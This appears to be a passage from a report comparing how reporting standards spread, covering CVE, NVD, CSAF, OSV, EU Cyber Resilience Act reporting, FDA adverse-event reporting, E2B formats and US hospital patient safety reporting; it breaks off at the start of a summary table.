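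OSVDB, a vulnerability database that volunteers started in 2002, competed with CVE. It had its own numbers and often covered flaws that CVE lacked. It closed in 2016, after its maintainers had complained for years that companies used the data without contributing. Its detailed records took skilled people a lot of time to produce, and the main beneficiaries were firms that sold security products. MITRE, which runs CVE, had a government sponsor. After 2016 it also recruited CNAs, the organizations authorized to assign CVE numbers, much faster, so companies increasingly numbered the flaws in their own products.

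### From 321 entries to 100,000 a year

CVE numbers originally had four digits after the year, which allowed 9,999 flaws annually. MITRE removed the limit in 2014. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new records for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the afternoon before.

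The pace of new CVE records rose sharply during the autumn. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, CISA put the total for 2026 at more than 67,000 on 18 September, and a forecasting site expected 96,000 by the end of the year. CISA's figure averages about 260 records a day up to mid-September. If CVE.ICU counts in roughly the same way, there were about 540 a day over the following eight weeks, and the total passed the forecast more than six weeks before the end of the year.

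Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people who search code with AI tools. Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, had directly accounted for 442 CVE numbers by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that CNAs have been clearing backlogs, projects on the code-hosting site GitHub publish more advisories, and researchers now look at open-source software that nobody used to examine.

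More CVE numbers don't mean proportionally more danger on any one network. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%. But 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws, twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total, and an administrator can't tell from a CVE number whether attackers use that flaw. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that even a severity score is not enough to set priorities, and that security teams also need to know whether attackers use a flaw and whether their own systems are exposed.

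### The funding scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day, as Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported. At the last minute, CISA used an option to extend the $57.8 million agreement by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025).

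MITRE's logging standard, Common Event Expression, ended quietly when its government sponsor withdrew. CVE's users acted to prevent the same outcome because they had built products and procedures around CVE and would have had to rebuild them. Members of the programme's board announced a CVE Foundation to look for other ways to run and fund the list, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of numbers in case the system faltered. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, later launched its own database, which gives flaws European identifiers beside their CVE numbers.

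CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the board heard in January 2026 that there would be no "funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Unnamed sources told the magazine that CVE had moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it, so outsiders don't know its value or duration. Some Europeans remain uneasy about depending on one American contract, and CSO Online reports early talks about amending EU law to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE.

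### NIST stops describing every flaw

A CVE record can contain so little that someone else has to add information before software can use it. For about twenty years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this through its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It added a severity score, the type of weakness, and a list of affected products in a standard notation to each new record, a process NIST calls enrichment. US taxpayers funded this work, which is partly why vendors could file short records.

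The arrangement depended on a manageable volume of submissions. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and a backlog began to build in early 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. On 15 April 2026, it stopped trying to enrich every record.

eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST still lists every other flaw but schedules no analysis of it unless a user asks by email. It has put every backlogged flaw published before 1 March 2026, nearly the whole backlog, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also no longer routinely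 adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

The CISA catalogue shows how a mandate can build on a standard that has already spread. CVE numbers had been in use for 22 years when, in 2021, CISA began requiring civilian federal agencies to repair the flaws in the catalogue by set dates. The catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE number.

Under the new policy, users depend much more on what vendors write, and vendors often write too little. Thompson and colleagues describe a flaw in Cisco's firewall software that NIST rated as more severe than Cisco did. Cisco's description said that an attacker would have to fake an internet address, but not that it had to be one specific address, which is much harder. In September 2026, CISA published a framework for improving CVE data. It proposes measures such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, but Mascellino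 notes that it sets no targets or deadlines.

### From CVRF to CSAF

A shared format would let vendors solve this themselves, because they know which of their products have the flaw. In May 2011 a consortium of technology companies, including Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, published the Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework (CVRF), an XML format for advisories. Some large vendors, such as Cisco and Microsoft, issued advisories in it. The consortium handed the work to the standards body OASIS in 2016, and the next major version, renamed CSAF 2.0, replaced XML with JSON. OASIS approved it in November 2022, and ISO and IEC adopted the same text in 2025 as ISO/IEC 20153. Governments and large buyers can now cite an international standard in contracts, but the adoption doesn't change what programmers have to build.

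A CSAF file has up to three parts. Only the first, which describes the document itself, is compulsory in every file. It contains a title, a category, the publisher's name and web address, an identifier, a status such as "draft" or "final", the release dates, and a history of revisions. A valid file can therefore say who published an advisory and when without mentioning a product or a flaw. The stricter profile for security advisories also requires the other two parts, a list of products and a list of vulnerabilities. For the FileServer flaw, these might read:

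```
"product_tree": { "full_product_names": [
  { "product_id": "P1", "name": "Exampleware FileServer 4.2.1" },
  { "product_id": "P2", "name": "Exampleware FileServer 4.2.2" } ] },
"vulnerabilities": [ {
  "cve": "CVE-1900-1234",
  "notes": [ { "category": "description",
               "text": "A remote user can skip the password check." } ],
  "product_status": { "known_affected": [ "P1" ], "fixed": [ "P2" ] } } ]
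```

The file identifies the flaw by its CVE number, so the file format builds on the CVE system. The last line is the useful one for software, because it lists which of the vendor's products are affected and which are repaired. A vendor can also declare a product "known not affected". This helps both the vendor and its customers, because scanners often flag a faulty component that a product contains but never uses, and customers then call the vendor's support line.

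CSAF also standardises how advisories are distributed. A publisher puts its files in a predictable place on its website with an index, and a "trusted provider" must also sign and hash them so that recipients can detect tampering.

### What the receiver needs first

To determine whether a customer is affected, the customer's computer must compare "Exampleware FileServer 4.2.1" in Exampleware's file with the customer's inventory. This only works if the inventory exists, is up to date, and uses a name the software can match. If an employee once typed "EXW file server, v4", the comparison fails. CSAF has fields for standard product identifiers, serial numbers and file hashes, but vendors may leave them empty.

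For *From Chaos to Consistency*, Wunder, Aurich and Benenson (2024) first interviewed three experienced German specialists about how they handle advisories. Two knew about CSAF but didn't use it, and the third worked for a company that had helped OASIS and published in the format. He gave the example of an advisory about the S7-1511 controller when the customer's list has only the S7-1500 family. Customers also need an asset management system to match advisories to their equipment, he said, "and that is usually lacking on the customer side".

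An online survey followed from September 2023 to February 2024 and collected 197 usable responses. More than half of the respondents lived in Germany, a quarter worked in education, and 87% rated their security knowledge as advanced or expert. On average they subscribed to 12 mailing lists or similar services, and they often received advisories about products they didn't have.

| Question to people who handle advisories | Answers |
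|---|---|
| Familiar with CSAF? | 26% familiar or very familiar, 40% slightly, 34% not at all |
| Do you automate the processing of advisories? | 33% yes, 25% would like to, 42% no |
| Is it easy to match affected systems to your own? | 24% yes, 43% no, most of the rest undecided |
| Does your organisation use an asset management system? | About 60% yes, at least 20% would like one |

Wunder and colleagues conclude that CSAF is rarely used, but this is partly an inference because their questionnaire asked about familiarity rather than use. Some respondents' tools may have read CSAF files without their knowledge. On the other hand, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) helped write the standard and promotes it, so a sample with fewer Germans might have known even less about it.

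Most survey respondents wanted all advisories to have the same structure and thought automation essential for handling them efficiently, yet 42% did not want to automate their own processing. Wunder and colleagues attribute this reluctance mainly to the effort of setting up and maintaining an inventory. Larger organisations and those that already had an inventory were more likely to automate, although the correlations were fairly weak.

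Several respondents also distrusted automation. One feared that automatically installed updates would break working systems because vendors test them badly. That is a reasonable objection to automatic patching, but CSAF only delivers information, and a person can still decide what to install. A more relevant concern among the interviewees was that mismatched product names would make the software skip an important advisory.

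### How many vendors publish in CSAF

Thompson and colleagues studied the senders of advisories. They combined the 379 CNAs with the 393 vendors named in CISA's advisories on industrial and medical equipment, for a total of 718 organisations after removing overlaps. In early 2024, two researchers searched each organisation's website for advisories and recorded the format.

Of the 718 organisations, 460 had public advisories. Of those, 30 (6.5%) published any in a structured, machine-readable format; 15 used CSAF and another eight used the JSON format of CVE records. The other 430 published ordinary web pages or PDF files, whose layout often changed over time even within one company. Only 293 of the 460 assessed severity at all.

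About 95% of the CNAs had public advisories, compared with 30% of the equipment vendors that were not CNAs. The CVE programme requires its CNAs to publish, which probably explains part of the gap, though companies that volunteer to become CNAs also tend to take security more seriously. The programme does not specify a format, and nearly all the CNAs chose web pages.

The count of 15 understates CSAF's reach, partly because the companies that publish in it tend to be large. Siemens and Red Hat, for example, each issue far more advisories than a small valve maker. Microsoft began publishing CSAF files in November 2024, after the count. CISA also issues its own equipment advisories in CSAF, so flaws in hundreds of vendors' products appear in the format whether or not the vendors use it themselves. The BSI also publishes its warnings in CSAF and runs a directory of organisations that offer CSAF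 files.

For a typical customer, though, CSAF saves little work when only some vendors use it. Someone with products from 40 vendors, five of which publish CSAF files, still has to read the emails from the other 35 and maintain the inventory. The customer gains substantially only when most of its vendors take part, and a vendor has little reason to take part until its customers ask. Thaler and Aboba suggest allowing five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed. CSAF 2.0 is too new to judge by that standard, but CVRF, which had the same purpose, has had that long.

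### OSV and the package registries

Programmers who build on open-source code have solved the matching problem in their own field. They download most of the code they reuse from registries, such as PyPI for the Python language, where each package has exactly one name and every release has a version number. Google launched a vulnerability database called OSV in February 2021 and worked with open-source communities on a common format that uses those names. A record could look like this:

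```
{
  "id": "PYSEC-1900-17",
  "modified": "2026-10-13T08:00:00Z",
  "aliases": [ "CVE-1900-1235" ],
  "affected": [ {
    "package": { "ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "examplepkg" },
    "ranges": [ { "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
      "events": [ { "introduced": "2.0" }, { "fixed": "2.3.4" } ] } ] } ]
}
```

A modern programming project normally keeps a file that lists the exact version of every package it installs, because the build tools need it. A scanner reads that file, finds examplepkg 2.3.1, determines that this version is in the affected range (after 2.0 and before 2.3.4), and warns the programmer. Nobody has to set up an inventory or guess whether two names mean the same product.

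| | CVE record | CSAF advisory | OSV record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual author | A CNA, often the vendor | The vendor, or an agency such as CISA | Volunteers at a registry, or GitHub |
| Name of the product | The CNA's wording | The vendor's wording, with optional identifiers | The package's unique name in its registry |
| Needed to check one's own systems | A person, or a database that has added product data | An accurate inventory with names that match | The list of packages that build tools already keep |

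The communities around Python, Rust and Go were among the first to adopt the format, and GitHub publishes its advisory database in it. These communities already collected reports about flaws in their own packages, each in a slightly different way, so they had data to convert and tools that needed it. The volunteers who write a registry's advisories often use that registry themselves, so they benefit from their own work. A registry could adopt the format without waiting for the others, and its users would get accurate warnings the same week. Google supplied the central database, and later a scanner, for free.

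OSV could spread without displacing CVE. Its "aliases" field links a registry's own identifier to the CVE number, if there is one, and a registry can publish a warning before anyone has assigned a number.

CSAF has made slower progress than OSV partly because it addresses a harder problem. A hospital's infusion pump, for example, isn't in any package registry. Its vendor may sell it under different names in different countries, and whether it is vulnerable can depend on the hardware revision or an optional module. OSV works so well because package registries had settled the names before anyone wrote the format.

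### The EU makes reporting compulsory

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. It covers "products with digital elements", which range from baby monitors and routers to business software. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law.

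A manufacturer must report a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer sends each report once, to the response team of the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. That team passes it on to the other countries where the product is on sale, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time.

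The format is a web form, which a person fills in and submits after logging in with a personal account and choosing the national team. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, says that the platform has no programming interface at this stage and is available only in English. A company can automate its preparations, but someone must still enter the result by hand. Even with a complete CSAF file ready, Exampleware would have to copy the file's contents into the form.

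ENISA's guide to the form lists 29 fields for an exploited vulnerability. The early warning requires the type of report, a title, a short summary, the manufacturer and product names, the affected versions, and the time the manufacturer became aware, plus the countries of sale if the manufacturer knows them. The platform fills in the manufacturer's name. The smallest valid report is short enough that a prepared company could file one in minutes.

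The later reports require much more information, mostly as free text. The final report must describe the severity and the impact, each in up to 4,000 characters, but it need not include a standard severity score. A national team comparing the severity of reports without scores will have to read each description. The CVE number is optional at every stage, which is reasonable because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone has numbered it, and ENISA, itself a CNA, can help to assign a number later.

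The first version of the platform also had two faults. Its countdown to the 72-hour notification started when the manufacturer submitted the early warning and ran for 48 hours. A manufacturer that sent its warning two hours after learning of an attack would see its deadline at hour 50, which was 22 hours too early. The error was largest for the companies that reported fastest. The form also had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, although the legal deadlines run from that moment. ENISA planned to fix both faults in later releases, and it upgraded the platform on 20 October.

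The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the reporting duty, but small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Open-source organisations have to report from December 2027 and face no fines. It is much less clear how often authorities will find out that a manufacturer failed to report. According to the Commission's guidance, the reporting period starts only after an initial assessment has given the manufacturer reasonable certainty, so a company that assesses slowly also reports late, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it delayed unnecessarily.

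This law has done little so far to spread CSAF. The reports it requires go to the authorities on a form. From December 2027 manufacturers must also publish information about the flaws they have fixed, including the affected products and the severity, but the Act doesn't prescribe a format. A web page is enough, and 430 of the 460 organisations that Thompson and colleagues studied used one. The Commission may still specify the format of the reports to authorities in later legislation, and ENISA says it may add a programming interface.

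ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. In the meantime, the authorities can partly check whether manufacturers are reporting, which few other receivers of reports can do. Security companies and CISA publicly list many of the flaws that attackers exploit, so a national team can look up a European manufacturer's products in those lists and see whether it filed anything. The authorities cannot make this check when only the manufacturer has noticed an attack.

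## Adverse event reports for drugs and hospital care

Drug regulators have collected reports of harm for much longer than cybersecurity agencies have. They need the reports because trials are too small to find rare reactions. If a drug harms one patient in 20,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 14% chance of including a case. Other cases are discovered after the drug goes on sale, when somebody notices a problem and tells the company or the regulator.

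In most countries, clinicians and patients can choose whether to report a suspected drug reaction. Drug companies must report the reactions they learn of. American hospitals may report their own errors voluntarily, and a federal law keeps many of those reports out of court.

### What a doctor or patient sends

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around the world. Doctors and dentists filled in a yellow card and posted it. Other health professionals were allowed to report later, and patients have been able to since 2005.

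Suppose that Mary Hall, the patient with the low sodium result, started a new blood-pressure tablet three weeks before her blood test, and that her doctor suspects the tablet. A valid Yellow Card needs only four items: something that identifies the patient (initials or an age will do), the drug, the suspected reaction, and a reporter the regulator can contact. The doctor doesn't have to show that the tablet caused the problem. For new medicines, which carry a black triangle on their package leaflets, the regulator asks for reports of every suspected reaction. For established medicines, if the patient is an adult, it asks only for reports of serious ones.

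The American equivalent is MedWatch, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in 1993. Health professionals use one form and patients use another, written in plain language since 2013. According to FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2025), the professional form takes about 40 minutes to complete and the patients' form about 28. FDA expects around 91,000 of these voluntary forms a year for drugs and biological products. A third form is for those legally required to report. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices but don't have to report reactions to drugs.

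FDA has worked hard to publicize MedWatch. Prescription drug advertisements aimed at the public must invite readers to report side effects, and pharmacies must give patients the phone number or web address. Neither measure changes what a doctor gains from reporting. The 40 minutes still come out of the doctor's working day, and the benefit goes to future patients whom the doctor will probably never meet. This case fits the right-hand column of the toy model, in which only the receiver gains from numbers.

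### Estimates of under-reporting

The best-known estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for reactions, for instance by going through patients' records, and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

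That range is too wide for a regulator to correct the totals by multiplying them by a fixed number. Each report represents fewer than six reactions if 82% go unreported, about 17 if 94% do, and 50 if 98% do.

A researcher who reads every record will find many mild, familiar reactions to old drugs, which schemes such as the Yellow Card don't ask doctors to report for adults. Counting these as unreported somewhat exaggerates the problem. But the median under-reporting rate was still about 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

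Alatawi and Hansen (2017) used a different method for the American system. They estimated how many people had taken certain drugs, used published reaction rates to calculate the expected number of reactions, and compared that with the number of reports FDA had received. For statins, the share reported ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% for some reactions to almost half for others. The method assumes that the published rates hold for ordinary patients, who are often older and sicker than people in trials. Still, the results show that a single figure for under-reporting hides huge differences between reactions, even for the same drug.

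In 2023, García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed surveys of health professionals to find out why they don't report adverse reactions. The most common reasons were the belief that only severe reactions are worth reporting and a lack of time or inclination. Some professionals also fear legal consequences, but legal protection won't persuade a doctor to report a reaction they consider too minor or too well known.

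A scheme that misses nine reactions in ten can still detect a new one. If a drug causes a rare and striking injury, a handful of reports may lead the regulator to investigate. FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) describes how the agency's drug centre reviews reports continually and publishes possible new risks every quarter. In one case, reports showed that staff were giving babies the wrong dose of nirsevimab, an antibody against a common lung virus, and FDA set up a monthly review of reports about the drug. When FDA confirms a new risk, it can require a label change, order further studies or, rarely, ask the company to withdraw the drug.

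Voluntary reports are much worse at measuring how often a reaction happens or whether one drug is safer than another. Shaheen Lakhan, a neurologist who analysed the FDA's public data in 2026, notes that regulatory warnings, media attention and lawsuits can all increase the number of reports. The ten products with the most reports in his analysis include Zantac, a heartburn drug that left the American market in 2020 and became the subject of many thousands of lawsuits.

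### The companies' duty

Suppose a patient is hospitalized with low sodium, a reaction that her drug's label doesn't mention. Her doctor isn't required to report the case to FDA and has no time for the MedWatch form, but phones the manufacturer to ask about the drug. The company must then report the case to FDA within 15 days, because the reaction is serious and unexpected. It can send reports of reactions that are not serious or are already on the label in batches, quarterly for the first three years after the drug's approval and annually after that.

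Drug companies' duty to report adverse reactions covers cases they learn about from doctors, patients, foreign regulators and medical journals. Companies must also keep records of every reaction they know about for ten years. This makes the duty enforceable, because an inspector can compare a company's records with the reports FDA received. An inspector can't check in the same way whether a doctor noticed a reaction if the doctor wrote nothing down.

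Reporting takes drug companies a lot of work. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting* (2026) estimates that 682 companies send about 2.1 million case reports a year, or roughly 3,000 each. Each report takes an hour to send and another 16 hours of record-keeping. With the periodic summaries, the total is nearly 28 million hours a year, equivalent to about 14,000 full-time jobs. FDA produced these round numbers for a paperwork notice, so they may be well off. Still, the companies file reliably, even though each case takes them something like 25 times the effort FDA expects of a doctor. They employ people to do this because they can't sell drugs otherwise.

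FDA's published counts show how differently the two groups have behaved.

| Reports FDA received | 1999 | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from clinicians and patients | 16,188 | 20,979 | 34,246 |
| From companies, urgent | 81,609 | 219,217 | 746,584 |
| From companies, other | not shown here | 230,065 | 508,303 |
| Companies' share of the total | not shown here | 95.5% | 97.3% |

The 1999 figures come from FDA's archived statistics and the later ones from FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015). FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, is the database that holds the reports. Over the 15 years, direct reports roughly doubled while urgent company reports rose ninefold. More recent figures suggest that companies still send about 96% of reports. FDA expects 91,000 voluntary forms a year, and the database has been growing by about 2.1 million reports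 a year.

Clinicians and patients contribute more than 4% of the information. The categories in FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015) include people who told the manufacturer, which then told FDA. Lakhan (2026) reports in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* that consumers account for 48% of all reports in the database. FDA expects to receive only about 33,000 consumer forms a year directly, so most consumer reports must have come through a company. Lakhan adds that FDA's new public dashboard puts manufacturers' submissions in the same category as reports from health professionals, so a reader who sees 49% there could easily think that doctors and pharmacists send FDA half of its reports.

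Gerald Dal Pan, the head of the FDA's drug safety office, said in 2015 that industry reporting had driven most of a fourfold increase in reports over ten years but that the exact reason was unknown, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*. One plausible cause is that companies now talk to patients far more often, through help lines and programmes that support people on expensive drugs. A company that phones 10,000 patients every month will hear from many who have had headaches, and it has to report them.

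### From paper to E2B

Regulators call the report of one patient's reaction an individual case safety report. Before electronic formats, a company that sold a drug in several countries filled in several paper versions of this report. In 1997 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules, published a shared electronic format called E2B. A revision a few years later was called E2B(R2).

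With E2B, drug companies had all four layers of a reporting standard. The format has numbered fields for the patient, the reactions, the drugs, the test results and a written account of the case. The vocabulary is MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms in which "low sodium" and "hyponatraemia" map to related codes. The channel is a secure electronic gateway from the company's database to the regulator's. The duty to report comes from national laws.

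The European Union made electronic reporting compulsory for companies in November 2005, but FDA didn't publish its equivalent rule until June 2014. In the meantime, FDA entered every electronic company report into its database, but people had to type in the paper ones, and it left out many that were neither urgent nor serious. Counts of reports sent don't show this loss. Of the 230,065 non-urgent company reports FDA received in 2006, only 42% reached the database. In 2014 it received more than twice as many and entered 83%. Companies met their legal duty with either format, so the electronic format mainly benefited FDA and anyone who used its data.

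### Fourteen years to a new version

ICH agreed on the next version, E2B(R3), in November 2012. It is based on ISO 27953-2, an international standard that uses an HL7 version 3 message and therefore the version 3 Reference Information Model. FDA adopted the guideline in February 2014, and Gaffney (2014) wrote in *FDA Adopts ICH Guideline on Transmission of Adverse Event Reports* that the standard was now in effect in all the ICH regions. However, companies could not send FDA reports in this format until almost ten years later.

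The difference between the versions is clear from how each would record a fact about Mary Hall. In R2, her sex takes one short line:

```
<patientsex>2</patientsex>
```

In R3, a comparable fact (her ethnicity, which FDA wants) looks roughly like this:

```
<observation classCode="OBS" moodCode="EVN">
  <code code="C16564" displayName="Patient Ethnicity Code"/>
  <value code="C41222"/>
</observation>
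```

The second example carries version 3's "mood" code, along with codes for what the observation is about and what the answer is. A programmer can guess the meaning of the first example but needs a manual for the second. FDA (2024) recommends including the readable name because it helps people and computers identify the code.

R3 does improve the data. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) gives examples including new and expanded fields, documents sent inside the report instead of separately, and a change in how companies record seriousness. Suppose a patient is hospitalized for low sodium and also has a mild rash. In R2 the company marks the whole case as serious, so a search for serious cases involving a rash will find it. In R3 the company marks each reaction separately, so only the low sodium is recorded as serious.

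Companies' questions to ICH illustrate the work involved. ICH (2025) answers them in a document that has gone through eight versions since 2014. One question was who counts as the patient if a man takes a drug and his partner then has a miscarriage. The answer is the woman. Another was about missing information. R3 has separate codes for "unknown", "masked" and "no information", and a sender may use only those permitted for the field in question. Until 2016, the list of units for a drug's strength did not include milligrams per millilitre, a very common unit for injections.

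Regulators then added their own requirements. *Reporting premarket and postmarket safety reports to FDA using ICH E2B(R3) standards* (De, Pei and Lee, 2023), FDA's briefing for companies, lists the American fields, such as the patient's race and ethnicity and the reporter's email address. FDA also made the sender's fax number a required field. A company that had already built R3 for Europe therefore had to rebuild part of it.

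The briefing also explains much of the American delay. FDA first planned to have companies use the older R2 for reports from clinical trials. It then decided, partly on the industry's advice, to introduce R3 for trials and marketed drugs at the same time. This required new technical specifications and new guidance, which needed official clearance. Software vendors then needed time to update their products. FDA published the first version of its American guide in 2016 and the second in 2022.

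The European Union made R3 compulsory at the end of June 2022. FDA began accepting it for marketed drugs in January 2024 and gave companies about two years to switch. In April 2026, it extended the period by six months and set a firm date of 1 October, according to its instructions to companies. FDA gave no separate reason for the extension in its notice. It kept the stricter timetable for clinical trials, and commercial sponsors have had to send trial reports in R3 since 1 April. Sponsors had previously sent these reports in the format for drug applications, according to *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format* (Eglovitch, 2026).

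FDA's instructions end acceptance of R2 on 30 September and list no later extension. They date from before the deadline, so they can't show whether FDA enforced it or how many companies were ready. The rule lets companies that can't produce E2B files type each case into a web form, the Safety Reporting Portal, so the new format doesn't affect them. A small firm with five reports a year has the same duty to report as a large one but doesn't have to buy the software. A company that already uses the electronic gateway can't go back to the web form.

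Hospitals that had a choice rarely adopted HL7's version 3 messages, but regulators were able to get drug companies to use one, even though it was similarly complex and the companies already had a working format. This was possible because the regulators received the reports and could refuse the old format, and because there were only a few hundred senders, most of which bought their software from specialist vendors. ICH also published rules for converting reports between R2 and R3, so a company could change its own database on a different date from its regulators. Even so, the new format became compulsory in Europe nearly ten years after the 2012 agreement, and FDA set its own date almost fourteen years after it. Until a regulator set a date, a company that switched early would have had to run both versions, the burden on early adopters that Farrell and Saloner described.

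### What the compulsory reports contain

In March 2026, FDA opened a public dashboard and began to merge its databases for drugs, devices, vaccines and other products into one Adverse Event Monitoring System. Lakhan examined the drug data on the first day and found 32.8 million reports, of which 8.8% involved a death and 54.6% were otherwise serious.

The patient's age is missing from 38.5% of the reports and the patient's sex from 12.4%. A mandate can make a company send a report in a fixed format, but the company knows only what the patient or doctor told it. If a caller to a help line mentions a dizzy spell and hangs up, the company may have a reportable case with no age, dose or medical history. The format lets the company leave those fields empty because otherwise it could not send the report.

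Drug names are also a problem. To rank products, Lakhan had to count exact text matches in the name field, so spelling differences or the use of both brand and generic names could split one drug into several. R3 should help because FDA now checks the names of American products against their official labels, but the older reports will stay as they are.

The database also doesn't show how many people took each drug. Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other diseases, has 662,612 reports, more than any other product on Lakhan's list. It has been on sale since 2002, huge numbers of people have taken it, and its maker has been in close contact with many of them. Any of these could explain the total even if Humira isn't unusually dangerous. Investigators who want a rate have to get the number of users from another source, such as insurance records.

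### Hospitals and confidential reports

The drug systems also receive some reports of mistakes, for example when a nurse misreads a label. But a hospital has reasons to keep quiet about its own errors. Suppose Mary Hall's tablet was safe, and her sodium fell because the ward gave her twice the prescribed dose for a week. A report would help other hospitals with the same confusing dose chart, but if Mary Hall's lawyer got hold of it, the lawyer could use it against the hospital.

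In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and recommended legal protection for people who reported errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital can send information about errors to a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body that studies such reports and advises its members. Courts generally can't order the hospital or the organization to hand over what they prepared for this purpose. A patient's medical record stays available to the patient's lawyer, because the hospital would have kept it anyway.

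The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, approves these organisations and publishes the Common Formats, a set of definitions and forms for describing what went wrong. First released in 2008, the formats distinguish incidents that reached the patient from near misses and from unsafe conditions, such as a confusing dose chart that no one has yet misread. A general form covers all three, and others cover common types of event such as falls, medication errors and surgery. The organisations can send reports in the Common Formats, with names removed, to a national database, but each of these steps is voluntary.

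*Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 review of the scheme by the Inspector General of the US health department, found that more than half of the general hospitals that treated Medicare patients worked with such an organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable, and most said that its feedback had helped them prevent further events. The national database had done much less well, publishing its first figures only that year, 14 years after the Act. The Inspector General recommended that AHRQ encourage the organisations to contribute more data, partly by accepting formats other than its own.

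The hospital's situation helps explain the gap between the two results. Its staff already record incidents in a commercial or home-made system with its own categories. The Patient Safety Organization can work with those categories because it knows its members and can phone them to ask what a category means. But somebody has to translate every report into the Common Formats before it can go into the national database. The hospital gets advice from its Patient Safety Organization whether or not anyone does the translation.

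Since 2017, larger hospitals that want contracts with insurers on the health insurance marketplaces have had to work with a Patient Safety Organization or run a comparable safety programme. This may explain some of the participation that the Inspector General found. The rule does not require a hospital to use the Common Formats or to allow its reports to be passed on.

In the toy model, fear of a lawsuit is part of the sender's burden of reporting. Suppose it accounts for 4 of the 10 units. Legal protection then cuts the burden to 6, but a sender that gains only 2 from reporting still won't report. Protection isn't enough to get hospitals to report to the national database. It can be enough to get them to share reports with a Patient Safety Organization, where they gain more because they receive advice in return.

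The protection also proved less certain than it looked. Many states require hospitals to keep or submit records of serious incidents, and hospitals argued that these records became confidential once sent to a Patient Safety Organization. Florida's supreme court rejected this argument in 2017, holding that a hospital could not use the federal Act to withhold incident records that state law required and that patients in Florida have a constitutional right to see. Hospital lawyers therefore have to decide which law each kind of document was written for.

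Another weakness is that confidentiality can protect only reports that somebody writes. For a study published in 2012, the Inspector General's staff checked whether hospitals' incident systems contained harmful events that doctors had found in Medicare patients' records. Hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events, often because they had not thought of them as something to report. A newer study by the Inspector General, published in July 2025 and covering patients treated in October 2018, found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm and had investigated only a few of the events they did capture. The two studies counted slightly differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it seems.

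These losses occur before reports go to a Patient Safety Organization, are translated into the Common Formats, and are either sent on or held back. The national database therefore contains only events that staff chose to record, at hospitals that chose to join, submitted by organisations that chose to contribute. AHRQ can use these reports to study how a particular kind of error happens, but not to calculate how often patients are harmed.

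## What separates the standards that spread from those that did not

The nine cases differ in how much work the sender had to do, who benefited, and what was already in place. The first table shows these conditions around the time most senders were deciding whether to adopt the standard.

| Standard | Work for the sender | Sender's gain | Receiver's gain | Mandate | Tools | Installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
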